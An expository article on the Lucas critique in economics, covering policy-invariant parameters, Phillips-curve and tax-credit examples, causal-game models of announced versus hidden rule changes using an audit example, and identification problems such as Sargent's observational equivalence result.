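# The Lucas critique: predicting how agents respond when the rules change

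## Why past behaviour can mislead about a new rule

The Lucas critique is an argument in economics about predicting the effects of a new government policy. A common method is to fit a statistical relationship to past data and use it to calculate what the new policy will do. But those data come from people's behaviour under an older policy. If the new policy gives people reason to act differently, the relationship may no longer hold, and the prediction can be wrong. The American economist Robert Lucas gave the argument its best-known form in 1976, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*.

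Lucas's main target was the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The large forecasting models of the day all contained some version of it, and simulations with them implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Economic theory gave no reason to expect this trade-off, and Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued in the late 1960s that a lasting rise in inflation would not change average unemployment. Lucas sided with the theory and argued that better data could not fix the models' error.

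A *policy rule* is a rule that a government, regulator, developer or overseer sets and may change, such as a central bank's formula for moving interest rates when inflation rises. A *regime* is a period or setting in which one policy rule is in force. The people and firms living under it have *decision rules*, which map what they observe to what they do. A household that spends most of any lasting rise in income and saves most of a windfall has a decision rule, even if it could not write the rule down. Game theorists and machine-learning researchers call a decision rule a "policy", which is easily confused with a policy rule.

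A *reduced-form relationship* is a statistical relationship between observed variables that an analyst estimates without separating the agents' goals and beliefs from the policy rule. A *structural parameter* is a quantity, such as a preference or a technological constraint, that the analyst assumes will stay the same when the policy rule changes. *Invariance* means staying the same under a stated class of changes. The class has to be stated because a quantity that stays the same when tax rates change may still change in a war.

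### How economists evaluated a new policy

Lucas described the standard practice with one equation:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x is the set of variables from outside the model, such as tax rates and government spending, and e is a set of random shocks. θ is a list of fixed numbers, such as the share of an extra dollar that households spend. Theory suggests the form of F, and the econometrician estimates θ. To evaluate a policy, the econometrician writes down a future path for the tax rates or spending in x, holds θ at its estimated values and runs the model forward. The econometrician then runs it again with another path and compares the results. The "long-run Phillips curve" of the period was a plot of average inflation and unemployment from many such runs.

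If θ is fixed, a model that forecasts the next quarter well will also evaluate policies well, because both tasks depend on the same numbers. Lucas denied that link, and his first evidence was how forecasters worked in practice. They made little use of data from before 1947, although annual series back to 1929 were easy to get and every observation, especially an extreme one, should help estimate a fixed θ. They also re-estimated their equations often. When a model had missed in the same direction for several periods, they shifted its intercept by the average miss before forecasting again. Forecasters at Wharton did better with these adjustments than the published Wharton model did without them.

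Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had recently proposed a statistical scheme that fits this conduct. In their scheme, θ drifts because each period's value is the last one plus a random step. An analyst can track θ one quarter ahead by giving recent data more weight. Over decades, however, the steps accumulate without limit, so a model with a small error in next quarter's forecast can still have an unlimited error in a long-run simulation. Good forecasts therefore did not imply good policy advice. The scheme did not show that policy caused the drift, and Lucas allowed that some of it came from other sources, such as new technology.

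### Why θ moves with the policy rule

Lucas based the causal claim on how people make decisions. Most decisions in a macroeconomic model depend on expectations about the future. A firm buying a machine must form a view of next year's prices and taxes, and it has no best decision rule if it knows only that prices will follow an "arbitrary" path. The firm's expectations shape its decision rule, which in turn affects the model's parameters, θ. An analyst who holds θ fixed while simulating a new policy is therefore assuming that people still expect the old one.

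More data from the old regime cannot solve this problem. Lucas's objection concerns the difference between true behaviour before and after the change, so it holds even if the econometrician has estimated the old θ exactly.

His replacement has two equations:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), e(t))

The government now follows a policy rule G with parameters λ, and η stands for random departures from it. A change of policy is a change in λ, whereas the older practice treated it as a new list of future values for x. The change acts directly, because a different rule produces different taxes and spending, and indirectly through θ(λ), because agents who face a different policy rule choose different decision rules. Simulation with a fixed θ captures only the direct effect. To capture both, the econometrician must learn how θ varies with λ, rather than a single set of values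 for θ.

To work out θ(λ), an analyst has to specify how beliefs respond to the rule. Lucas used *rational expectations*, an assumption he took from John Muth, under which agents' beliefs about future variables match the true distribution of those variables, given what the agents know. The analyst can then compute the new beliefs from the new rule. Even without rational expectations, the old θ is wrong for the new regime if beliefs respond to the rule at all. This includes cases where agents learn slowly or badly, though the analyst then has less idea what the new θ will be.

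Lucas's simplest illustration is a household that spends a fixed fraction of its *permanent income*, the constant income that would be worth as much as the income it expects to receive. Suppose its past income has varied through both lasting changes and temporary noise. Muth had shown that the best forecast of its income is then a weighted average of past incomes, with weights that shrink geometrically as the incomes get older. An econometrician who watches this household for years will find that its spending depends on current and past income with stable weights, and will forecast that spending well.

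Now the government grants the household an income supplement and tells it that the supplement is permanent. The household's spending rises at once by the full amount its decision rule implies. The fitted equation treats the supplement like past rises in income, which were partly noise, so it predicts a gradual response. With a discount factor of 0.95 and weights on past income that halve each period, Lucas's formulas put the forecast at about 53 per cent of the true effect in the first period, 76 per cent in the second and 88 per cent in the third.

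The error dies out if the supplement is constant, but it persists if the supplement grows by 3 per cent a period. The household then counts the future growth as part of its permanent income, while the fitted equation is purely backward-looking. With the other numbers unchanged, the forecast settles at about 42 per cent of the true effect.

### The Phillips curve

For inflation and output Lucas adapted a model from his own *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* (1973). Suppliers sell the same good in many separate markets, and each sees the price in its own market only. A supplier wants to produce more when its price is high relative to prices elsewhere. A rise in all prices together gives it no such reason. Write p(i) for the price in market i and p for the general price level, both in logarithms. Then:

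output in market i, above normal = β · (p(i) − the supplier's estimate of p)

The parameter β measures how readily suppliers shift production towards favourable times. It depends on how well goods can be stored and on how willing people are to work more now and less later. Lucas treated β as structural.

The supplier has to estimate p from limited information. Past experience leads it to expect a general price level p̄, and the actual level varies around p̄ with variance σ². The price in its own market differs from the general level by a local amount with variance τ². When the supplier sees a price above p̄, it cannot tell whether all prices have risen or only its own. If both components follow normal distributions, its best guess puts the fraction τ²/(σ²+τ²) of the surprise down to local causes and the rest down to general inflation. Only the local part is a reason to produce more, so output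 in the market rises by

β · τ²/(σ²+τ²) · (p(i) − p̄)

Averaging over a large number of markets makes the local price differences cancel, which leaves

total output above normal = β · τ²/(σ²+τ²) · (p − p̄)

Suppose suppliers expect prices to rise by π a year. Then p̄ is last year's price level plus π, and the term in brackets is actual inflation minus expected inflation. Within one regime, a plot of output against inflation will show a steady upward-sloping line with slope β·τ²/(σ²+τ²). This is a Phillips curve with output in place of unemployment. Tastes, technology and market conditions fix β and τ², but σ² and π depend heavily on monetary and fiscal policy.

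Suppose β, τ² and σ² all equal 1, so that the slope is one half, and inflation has averaged 2 per cent. The government now proposes to raise it to 6 per cent. According to the fitted line, the four extra points of inflation will keep output 2 per cent higher. But once suppliers expect 6 per cent inflation, it no longer surprises them, and average output is the same as before. The slope is still one half, but the line has shifted because its intercept depended on the old expected inflation rate.

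A different change of rule alters the slope itself. If the government keeps average inflation the same but manages demand more erratically, so that σ² rises from 1 to 3, the slope falls from one half to one quarter. A supplier who sees a price 4 per cent above what it expected now attributes three of the four points to general inflation, up from two. An inflation surprise of 2 per cent therefore raises output by 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

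The error can also be small. If σ² rises only from 1 to 1.1, the formula implies that the slope falls from 0.50 to 0.48, a difference most forecasters would consider minor. Lucas showed that the estimated relationship changes with the policy rule, but the size of the change has to be determined case by case.

Econometricians at the time knew that expectations lag behind events, so they added past inflation rates to the equation and summed the coefficients. They took a nonzero sum as evidence of a permanent trade-off. Lucas showed why this test fails. Suppose inflation is persistent, so that half of any rise carries over into the next year. Suppliers will use last year's inflation to predict this year's, and with a slope of one half, the coefficients are ½ on current inflation and −¼ on last year's. They sum to ¼, which would normally be read as meaning that four extra points of inflation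 permanently raise output by 1 per cent. In the model, the long-run gain is zero. The lag coefficient reflects how suppliers forecast inflation when high inflation tends to fade, and that way of forecasting no longer works if the government keeps inflation high.

The 1973 paper had already compared this theory with annual data from eighteen countries for 1951 to 1967. In the United States, one extra per cent of growth in total money spending went with 0.91 per cent more output in the same year. In Argentina, where spending was far more volatile, the figure was 0.011 per cent. Lucas remarked that the trade-off in a stable country looks favourable as long as nobody uses it. The contrast between stable and volatile countries rests almost entirely on Argentina and Paraguay, and the pattern is hard to see among the other sixteen. For example, Sweden had steadier spending growth than Canada, so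 its output should have responded more, but the estimates were 0.287 for Sweden and 0.759 for Canada. Not every study of changes over time found the mechanism at work either. Froyen and Waud (1985), in *Demand Variability, Supply Shocks and the Output-Inflation Tradeoff*, examined a shift from a positive to a negative correlation between inflation and output growth, and concluded that more variable demand had not contributed significantly to it.

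### An investment tax credit

The old practice overstates the effect of policy in the Phillips curve example and understates it in Lucas's tax example. An investment tax credit refunds part of the price of new equipment. A government that wants to fight recessions will offer the credit temporarily, so that firms buy equipment sooner. The leading estimates of how such taxes affect investment, by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, treated every tax change as permanent.

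A firm's cost of using a machine for one year depends on what it pays for the machine, its cost of capital, and the value of what is left at the end of the year. If the machine's price is 1 and the credit is a fraction ψ of that price, the firm pays 1 − ψ. Its capital costs r = 0.14 a year. With depreciation d = 0.15, the firm has 0.85 of a machine left after a year, which is worth the price of equivalent new equipment at that time, minus any credit then available. So a credit today makes the machine cheaper to buy, and a credit next year lowers the value of what the firm will have left.

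If firms believe the credit is permanent, each saves 1.14ψ on the purchase and its financing but loses 0.85ψ on the value of the used machine, for a net saving of 0.29ψ.

At the opposite extreme, the credit is on one year and off the next. In a year with the credit, the firm saves 1.14ψ and loses nothing later, because the credit will be gone when it values its used machine. In a year without the credit, the firm invests less because it knows the credit's return will lower the value of anything bought now by 0.85ψ. The firm's cost therefore differs by 1.99ψ between the two years, compared with 0.29ψ for a credit that firms expect to last. In Lucas's model the desired stock of capital moves in proportion to this cost, so switching on the alternating credit has about seven times the effect of switching on the lasting one.

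For cases in between, let q be the probability that an absent credit appears next year, and p the probability that a present credit continues. The effect of switching it on is proportional to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d)

Lucas thought a more realistic credit would be off for five years and on for one, on average. That makes q one fifth and p zero, so the expression equals 1.14 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 1.31. Dividing by 0.29 shows that the effect of switching this credit on is about 4.5 times what an adviser would predict from the estimate for permanent credits. The critique therefore does not imply that governments cannot influence the economy.

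The figures compare years with and without the credit under a regime that firms already understand, so they do not measure what happens when a government first adopts one. Averaged over all years, the intermittent credit lowers the cost of capital by only a sixth as much as a permanent one, since it is on for one year in six. Nearly all of its large effect comes from changing when firms invest. The ratios also depend on the assumption that firms adjust their capital fully within a year, and Lucas expected realistic delays to lower the ratio of 4.5 somewhat.

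### What agents must know about the new rule

Lucas did not dispute the forecasters' success. He thought his argument mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting, because people usually adapt slowly and forecasters correct for drift as it appears. But he warned against assuming that policy advice is safe if it is limited to the short term. If a government imposes an income tax surcharge and says it is temporary, households will pay part of it out of savings. The share of disposable income they spend jumps in the first quarter, so a model that uses the old share gets their spending wrong immediately.

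Lucas's method can predict behaviour under a new rule only if agents know the rule, as they do in each of the examples. A policy maker who wants to forecast how citizens will respond therefore has to tell them the rule. When a government changes course through a series of unexplained decisions, people discover the pattern gradually, and for a time they may see only more noise than before. Lucas held that nobody could then predict how θ would change, with his method or any other. He said the same of one-off measures. To evaluate the American investment tax credit of 1962 properly, an analyst would have to know what rule firms thought the government was following, and since the credit was new, that might be impossible to find out.

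This is also why Lucas preferred to study fixed rules. He saw no proof that they lead to better results than the judgement of a capable official. He argued that an economist can compare the consequences of known rules but has no comparable way to evaluate discretion in advance. The comparison depends on a demanding condition, which is that firms know the rule and believe it will be followed. If they doubt an announced change, their beliefs may match neither the old rule nor the new one, and the analyst has no formula for those beliefs.

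Lucas stated the argument as a syllogism. The equations of an econometric model consist of people's optimal decision rules, and those rules change when the processes that matter to the decision maker change, so any change of policy changes the equations. An argument this general has exceptions. An equation may describe a physical process or a fixed habit, which involves no choice that could respond to the policy. Agents may not notice the new rule, or it may not affect anything they care about. A decision rule may also change too little to matter, as with the slope that went from 0.50 to 0.48. Anyone who wants to keep using an old estimate under a new rule is relying on one of these exceptions and ought to be able to say which.

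### The earlier idea of autonomy

Lucas wrote that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms. He pointed to a 1953 essay by Jacob Marschak, who had also seen that some policy questions can be answered without a complete model. The idea goes back at least to 1938, when the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wrote a memorandum for the League of Nations on Jan Tinbergen's statistical models of the business cycle. Hendry and Morgan (1995) later published the memorandum as *Autonomy of Economic Relations*. Frisch admired Tinbergen's work, but objected that Tinbergen took the curves he had fitted to be the same relations that economic theory describes, and hardly discussed whether they were.

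A fitted curve may lack what Frisch called autonomy. A contributor to the conference record *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* explained that a feature is autonomous if it stays the same when other things change. Trygve Haavelmo, who took the idea from Frisch, illustrated it in 1944 with a car. A driver on a flat, dry road can accurately measure how the car's top speed depends on the position of the accelerator. That relationship is good enough for driving on that road, but it breaks down as soon as any part of the engine changes, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics that govern the engine still hold. For Haavelmo, a relation is more autonomous the more changes in the rest of the system it would survive.

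He also gave a policy example, in which banks raise their interest rate whenever they lend more than they take in as deposits. The excess lending also pushes prices up, so the records show prices and interest rates rising together. A central planner who concluded that a higher rate causes higher prices would have mistaken the banks' rule for a fact about the economy. If the banks abandon the rule, the pattern disappears. Later in the same *Study week*, Haavelmo made the general point that the past and a new economic regime may be linked by a parameter that keeps its value in both, even though the average of one variable for a given value of another does not.

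Lucas also doubted equations that an economist of the 1940s might have accepted as autonomous. In Haavelmo's banking example, savings depend partly on the price changes people expect, and Haavelmo used the current rate of price change as a proxy for those expectations. Lucas's argument implies that the coefficient on this proxy depends on how prices usually behave, and therefore on the policy rule. To find something that stays the same when the rule changes, economists have to look at the preferences and technology underlying such equations.

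Whether any parameters stay stable when policy changes is an empirical question. The terms "structural" and "policy invariant" come from the Cowles Commission, the American research group that did much of the founding work in econometrics. In *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, Heckman (1999) judged that economic data had so far yielded few parameters stable enough to deserve those terms. Lucas himself assumed that the β in his model was stable when he compared eighteen countries, writing that one would expect it to be reasonably stable over time and between economies at a similar level of development.

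## Stating the question: who learns of the change before choosing

Suppose an auditor checks agents at random and penalises those it catches breaking a rule. It plans to check three times as often, and a colleague asks how that will affect the number of violations. The answer depends on details the question leaves out, above all whether the agents will know about the extra audits when they decide what to do.

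A small model shows how much this matters. Each agent knows what it would gain by breaking the rule, and gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent does not know whether the auditor will pick it, so it breaks the rule when its gain exceeds the penalty it expects to pay, which is the audit rate times the penalty. As long as that product is below 1:

share of agents who break the rule = 1 − audit rate × penalty

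With a penalty of 2 and an audit rate of 0.1, agents with gains above 0.2 break the rule, and the violation rate is 0.8. The auditor then raises the audit rate to 0.3. If the agents do not know, they behave as before and the violation rate stays at 0.8. If they do know, only agents with gains above 0.6 break the rule, and the violation rate falls to 0.4. The auditor caught 8 violations per 100 agents before the change, and afterward catches 24 if the agents do not know and 12 if they do. Because the number caught rises in both cases, it would be a poor guide to how many violations occur.

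### Drawing the problem as a causal game

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, developed a diagram for such problems called a causal game. Arrows join chance variables, decisions and payoffs. An arrow into a chance variable or a payoff marks a direct cause, while an arrow into a decision marks something the agent observes before deciding. In the audit model, the agent's gain and the audit are chance variables, and the payoff depends on both and on the decision. An arrow runs to the decision from the gain but not from the audit, because the agent cannot see whether an audit is coming.

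The analyst supplies probabilities for every chance variable and payoff, given its direct causes, but not for the decisions. Each agent supplies a rule for its own decision, which gives the probability of each action for each thing the agent might observe. Once every decision has a rule, the game is an ordinary causal model.

The diagram still does not show why an agent has one decision rule and not another, so Hammond and colleagues attach a *mechanism variable* to each variable in it. For a decision, this is the agent's decision rule. For anything else, it is the set of parameters that generate the variable, such as the audit rate or the size of the penalty. Ordinary causal models assume that an outsider can change one mechanism and leave the rest as they were. This assumption fails for agents because they choose their decision rules in light of the other mechanisms, and the diagram needs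 extra arrows to show that dependence.

An arrow from the audit rate to the agent's decision rule represents Lucas's θ(λ) in a graph. The notation is easy to confuse because Hammond and colleagues write Θ for the parameters, which correspond to Lucas's λ, and Π for decision rules, which correspond to his θ.

### How the agents choose, and which arrows are needed

An arrow shows that a decision rule may depend on something, without showing how. For that the analyst needs a *rationality relation*, an assumption that links each setting of the mechanisms to the decision rules the agent might then choose. It has to allow at least one decision rule for every setting, and it may allow several. The usual assumption is best response:

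allowed decision rules = those that maximise the agent's expected payoff, given the parameters and the other agents' decision rules

If every agent has a single decision and all choose best responses to one another, the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own decision rule. The analyst can also assume something weaker, with a relation that allows any decision rule within a small margin of the best one, or that describes an agent acting at random. If an agent has a fixed habit, its relation gives the same decision rule whatever the mechanisms are, so all the arrows into that decision rule disappear.

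Hammond and colleagues also assume that every agent knows all the parameter values. They note that one can relax this assumption, but doing so adds complications, which they leave aside.

Because a relation can allow several decision rules, a question about a new policy rule can have several correct answers. Hammond and colleagues define the answer as a set, with one member for each combination of decision rules that satisfies all the relations after the change. An analyst can report the range of answers or check whether a result holds in every equilibrium. To narrow the set to one number, the analyst must also assume which equilibrium the agents will reach.

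Many possible arrows turn out to be unnecessary. A mechanism is *relevant* to a decision rule if changing that mechanism alone can change the set of decision rules the relation allows. For best responses, an analyst can check this from the diagram without knowing any of the numbers. The check uses d-separation, a standard method for reading off a causal graph whether one variable can carry information about another once certain variables are known. The arrow is needed if either of these conditions holds:

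- Given the decision and what the agent observes, an open path still links the mechanism to a payoff that the agent cares about and can affect.
- An open path links the mechanism to what the agent observes.

The audit rate meets the first condition because it affects whether the agent is audited, and an audit affects the payoff. The penalty meets it too. If audits carried no penalty and had no other effect on the agent's payoff, the audit rate would not affect the payoff either, and an analyst could safely apply the old decision rule to a new rate.

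The distribution of gains meets only the condition about observations. An agent that knows its own gain has no reason to care how common such gains are, so its threshold doesn't change. The distribution matters in one odd case. If gains never exceed 0.5, a decision rule can prescribe a foolish choice for a gain of 0.9 without reducing the agent's payoff, but the mistake will matter once a change makes such gains possible. An analyst who assumes that agents choose sensibly even in situations that never arise can drop this condition.

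An arrow means that the decision rule would change for some values of the parameters, though it may barely change for the actual ones. A missing arrow rules out only a direct effect, because the definition holds the other agents' decision rules fixed. A change can still affect an agent indirectly, by altering what another agent does.

### Announced and hidden changes

An *announced change* is one that agents know of before they choose their decision rules. To predict its effect, the analyst changes the game and then solves it. A *hidden change* comes after agents have fixed their decision rules, so the analyst solves the old game first and then changes it. Hammond and colleagues call these pre-policy and post-policy interventions. The distinction depends on what agents know when they choose, not on when the change takes effect. A rule published today is an announced change even if it takes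 effect next year, while one that has operated in secret for a year is still hidden.

Their main example has a worker and a firm. The worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, and values a job at 5. University costs a hard-working person 1 and a lazy person 2. The firm wants hard workers but sees only whether an applicant went to university. Now somebody forces the worker to attend, unknown to the firm. The worker's expected payoff is −3/2 or 7/2, depending on the equilibrium. If workers normally all skip university, the firm never meets a graduate, and its decision rule may say to reject one. The worker then bears an average cost of 1.5 and gets no job. In the equilibria where some workers do attend, the firm hires graduates, and the worker gets 5 − 1.5. (The two figures are the ends of a range, because a firm that never meets graduates might also hire them with some probability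 in between.)

If a lottery sends workers to university with probability one half and the firm knows this, the worker gets 17/4. Attendance no longer reveals anything about the worker, so the firm does best to hire everyone, and the worker's average cost is 0.75. These figures come from different measures, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of telling the firm. Compulsory attendance that the firm knows about makes a cleaner comparison. Because the firm has been told, it expects a graduate to be hard-working half the time and prefers to hire, which removes the bad outcome and gives the worker 7/2 for certain.

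A plan that relies on people understanding a new rule can turn out much worse than calculated if they do not. Sims (1982), in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, pointed out that the idea that it is cautious to assume agents know the rule and respond as well as they can comes from zero-sum games, where one side's loss is the other's gain and an opponent's mistake can only help. Governments are not playing such a game against the public. In the audit model, an auditor who assumes agents have heard of the 0.3 rate expects violations of 0.4, but gets 0.8 if they have not.

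### When the auditor adapts too

So far the audit rate has been a number that somebody sets. Suppose instead that the auditor chooses it, and that an audit costs 0.6 while catching a violation is worth 1. Auditing is then worthwhile only when the violation rate is at least 0.6. The audit rate is now the auditor's decision rule. It depends on the agents' decision rule, which also depends on it, so the mechanism variables form a loop.

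With a penalty of 2, the loop settles at an audit rate of 0.2 and a violation rate of 0.6. If the violation rate were higher, the auditor would want to audit everyone, and no agent would break the rule. If it were lower, the auditor would stop auditing, and every agent would break the rule. At exactly 0.6, the auditor is indifferent between an audit rate of 0.2 and any other.

The government now doubles the penalty to 4. If the audit rate stays at 0.2, agents compare their gains with 0.8, and violations fall from 0.6 to 0.2. But at that level four audits in five find nothing, and the auditor cuts back. The new equilibrium has an audit rate of 0.1, at which agents again compare their gains with 0.4, and violations are back at 0.6. The heavier penalty has halved the number of audits and left behaviour alone. (The calculation finds the resting point. It does not show how the two sides get there,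 or how long violations stay low on the way.)

The penalty does not enter the auditor's payoff, so no arrow runs from it to the auditor's decision rule. An analyst who inferred from this that the audit rate is fixed would predict that violations fall to 0.2. In this model, however, violations fall when audits become cheaper, not when the penalty rises. If the cost of an audit falls from 0.6 to 0.3, violations have to fall to 0.3 before auditing stops being worthwhile.

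The same auditor has trouble making a credible promise. Suppose the penalty is back at 2 and the auditor announces a rate of 0.3. If agents believe the announcement, they will cut violations to 0.4, at which point the auditor no longer wants to audit. Agents who foresee this have little reason to believe the announcement. More generally, once people have acted on a plan, the planner often has reason to abandon it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in 1977, and Sims later described it. A law that binds the auditor to its rate would solve the problem here, and would also make the prediction of 0.2 under the doubled penalty correct.

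### Changes that only some agents see

That prediction would also come true if the agents heard of the new penalty but the auditor did not. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to such cases, where each agent may know of some changes and not others. The method alternates between solving the game and changing it. For the doubled penalty, the analyst solves the old game and fixes the auditor's decision rule at 0.2, since the auditor will learn nothing more. The analyst then doubles the penalty and lets the agents choose again, which gives violations of 0.2.

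Mishra and colleagues proved that an analyst can represent any pattern of knowledge with such a sequence, provided some steps may undo earlier ones. In one of their cases, the worker has another job offer that the firm does not know about, and the firm has a hiring quota that the worker does not know about. The analyst can add the offer and let the worker choose, then remove the offer, add the quota and let the firm choose, and finally restore the offer to compute the outcome. Fully announced and fully hidden changes are the two extremes of this scheme. Solving the game repeatedly is feasible only when it is small or has a simple structure.

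The same device covers false announcements. If the auditor announces an audit rate of 0.3 and the agents believe it, violations fall to 0.4 even if the actual rate stays at 0.1.

Mishra and colleagues also show that a reward can backfire when only one player knows about it. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 5 and the other loses nothing. A designer then raises each player's payoff for mutual cooperation to 0 and tells only Alice. Bob still defects. Alice now sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and Mishra and colleagues assume she picks between them at random. The expected total payoff falls from −4 to −4.5.

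This result depends on Alice believing that Bob has also heard the news. If she knew he had not, she would expect him to defect and would defect too, leaving the total at −4. The audit model is just as sensitive to beliefs about who has heard. If agents hear of the doubled penalty and wrongly assume that the auditor has heard too, they expect it to cut its audit rate to 0.1, and violations stay at 0.6 even though the true rate is still 0.2. So the analyst has to state both who knows of a change and what each party believes about the others' knowledge.

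A complete question about the penalty might therefore be stated as follows. Suppose the penalty rises from 2 to 4, and both sides learn this before choosing and know that the other has learned it. The auditor is free to change its rate, and both sides choose best responses. What share of agents will break the rule? The answer is 0.6.

### Changes that agents already thought possible

All of these calculations assume that agents expected the old policy rule to last. Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon (1984), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: Note*, objected that a change agents thought possible is part of the old regime. If agents gave the change some probability, their old decision rules already allowed for it, and nothing structural has changed. If they gave it no probability and it happened, their beliefs were wrong, which contradicts rational expectations.

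In a causal game, the objection amounts to moving the audit rate from the mechanisms to the chance variables. Suppose the government draws the rate each January, 0.1 with probability 0.9 and 0.3 with probability 0.1, and posts it before agents choose. Agents break the rule when their gain exceeds the posted rate times the penalty. With a penalty of 2, the violation rate is 0.8 in ordinary years and 0.4 in strict ones, but the agents' decision rule is the same in both. A change in the probabilities would count as a new policy rule. Lucas had already treated switches of his investment tax credit on and off as events within a regime, and Leeper and Zha (2003) later modelled the regime itself as changing at random. The regress has no natural end, since agents might also have expected the probabilities to change.

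Sims argued more broadly that policy makers seldom choose a permanent rule. They review their plans every few months, and the people and institutions involved shift in ways the public cannot fully predict. He therefore thought it better to treat a policy action as carrying out a fixed or slowly changing rule, and called the rational expectations critique a "cautionary footnote" to ordinary policy analysis. Sims compared the problem to a tax on peanuts. The tax's effect depends on both supply and demand, but an analyst who knows how the tax has moved prices and quantities can predict that effect without separating the two. Likewise, a reduced-form model can include the effects of policy actions through expectations.

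This works for kinds of action the government has taken before, under conditions that people understood in the same way. Past strict years are a good guide to the next strict year, but a weaker guide to an audit rate of 0.9, or to a permanent rate of 0.3 if agents make long-lived choices such as installing compliance equipment. Sims himself accepted that the critique was correct in principle as a warning.

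One reply to the objection is to distinguish counterfactuals from forecasts. A counterfactual compares two worlds, for example one where the audit rate has always been 0.1 and one where it has always been 0.3. Agents in each world correctly believe that their rule is permanent and never face a surprise change, so comparing 0.8 with 0.4 involves no contradiction. A forecast concerns what will happen in the actual world after the rule changes, which depends on what agents expected beforehand and how long they think the new rule will last.

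The reply gives Lucas's question a consistent meaning, but someone about to change a rule usually wants a forecast. The counterfactual works as a forecast only in the long run, if the new rule stays in place until people believe in it. Sims acknowledged that the assumption of rational expectations is less unrealistic in that case.

Even with this reply, the numbers that go into the counterfactual can be wrong, because they come from a history in which agents may have expected a change. Suppose the agents in the January example have to choose before the government posts the rate. They expect 0.12 on average, and violations are 0.76. An analyst who does not know how much weight they give the penalty, and who assumes they expect 0.1 for certain, will estimate that weight at 2.4 when it is actually 2. The analyst will then predict violations of 0.28 under a permanent, announced rate of 0.3, when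 the correct figure is 0.4.

In *Equilibrium Counterfactuals*, Chemla and Hennessy (2021) study this error in models that economists use to advise governments. These models usually treat the current policy as permanent, even though they are used to advise on changing it. Their example is the American corporate tax cut of 2017. Firms that expect a tax cut borrow less, because the tax deduction for interest will soon be worth less to them. An econometrician who ignores that expectation concludes that firms avoid debt because bankruptcy is very costly, and in the calibrated example overstates bankruptcy costs eightfold. The example assumes that the econometrician is right about everything else and that firms foresee the cut, so it illustrates how large the error can be but doesn't measure the error in published work. In other cases the estimate can be too low or have the wrong sign.

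The remedy is to repeat the estimation. The econometrician starts with a provisional recommendation, estimates the parameter as if firms expected the government to follow it, works out the best policy given that estimate, and starts again with that policy as the new recommendation. The process stops when the new recommendation matches the one assumed in the estimation. This corrects the bias only if firms anticipate the recommendation. If they never considered that the policy might change, the ordinary method is correct, because it assumes that they expect the current policy to last.

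## What data from the old rules can settle

The audit figures so far came from a model that specified how agents choose. An analyst advising a real auditor instead has records of past violations, and must work out from them how agents will respond to a new rule. This makes the Lucas critique a problem of *identification*, which means determining whether an unlimited amount of the available kind of data would settle the answer under the stated assumptions. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) also describes the critique as an identification problem, and argues that Lucas overstated his case when he treated the problem as insoluble in principle. How much an analyst can learn depends on which rules the agents have lived under and what the analyst is willing to assume.

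*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) reports that econometricians use more than two dozen terms for identification. The most useful definition here comes from *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008). Two accounts of how agents behave are *observationally equivalent* if they imply the same distribution for everything the analyst can observe. The data identify an answer if all observationally equivalent accounts agree on it. An analyst can therefore prove that the data cannot settle a question by finding two observationally equivalent accounts that give different answers.

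### Two kinds of agent with the same record

In the audit example, gains are evenly spread, the audit rate has always been 0.1 and the penalty is 2. Agents may be weighing their gain against the expected penalty of 0.2, or they may be breaking the rule out of habit whenever the gain exceeds 0.2. The violation rate is 0.8 in both cases, and an analyst who could see every agent's gain would find the same threshold.

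| Situation (penalty 2 throughout) | Violations if agents weigh penalties | Violations if agents act from habit |
|---|---|---|
| Old regime, audit rate 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hidden rise to 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Announced rise to 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Announced rise to 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The old records therefore do not identify the effect of announcing a rate of 0.3. More years of the same records would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise. The records also fit a mixed population. If a share h of agents acts from habit, violations at the new rate will be 0.4 + 0.4h, but the old records would look the same for any h from 0 to 1.

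Hidden experiments cannot distinguish the two kinds of agent. If the auditor picked agents at random and secretly audited them at a rate of 0.3, the experiment would be sound by ordinary standards, but both kinds would respond identically because they have the same decision rule and a hidden change does not alter it. The same is true of any other hidden change. Secret tests can map the decision rule in detail, including what agents do with gains that seldom occur, but they cannot reveal the agents' reasons for having that rule, which determine how they respond to an announced change.

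If the secret audits go on long enough for agents to notice how often they get caught, the change is no longer hidden and the two kinds begin to differ. Even then, agents may see the change as a temporary disturbance. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) makes the Lucas critique depend on whether agents perceive an intervention as a disturbance within a stable regime or as a change that alters their decision rules.

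### Sargent's two theories of money

*The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (Thomas Sargent, 1975, published in 1976) proved a general result of this kind. Economists disagreed about whether a central bank could steady output by adjusting the money supply in response to past events. One theory held that any change in the money supply affects output, and the other that only changes the public did not expect have an effect.

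A stripped-down version shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Let y be output and m the money supply, both measured as deviations from trend, and let u stand for all other shocks. The central bank has been following this policy rule:

m(t) = 0.5·m(t−1) + surprise(t)

The two theories are:

any change matters: y(t) = 0.8·y(t−1) + m(t) − 0.5·m(t−1) + u(t)

only surprises matter: y(t) = 0.8·y(t−1) + surprise(t) + u(t)

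Under this policy rule the surprise equals m(t) − 0.5·m(t−1), so the two equations give the same output in every period, with the same errors. The coefficient of −0.5 may be a lasting feature of the economy, or it may exist only because the public uses the bank's rule to forecast money.

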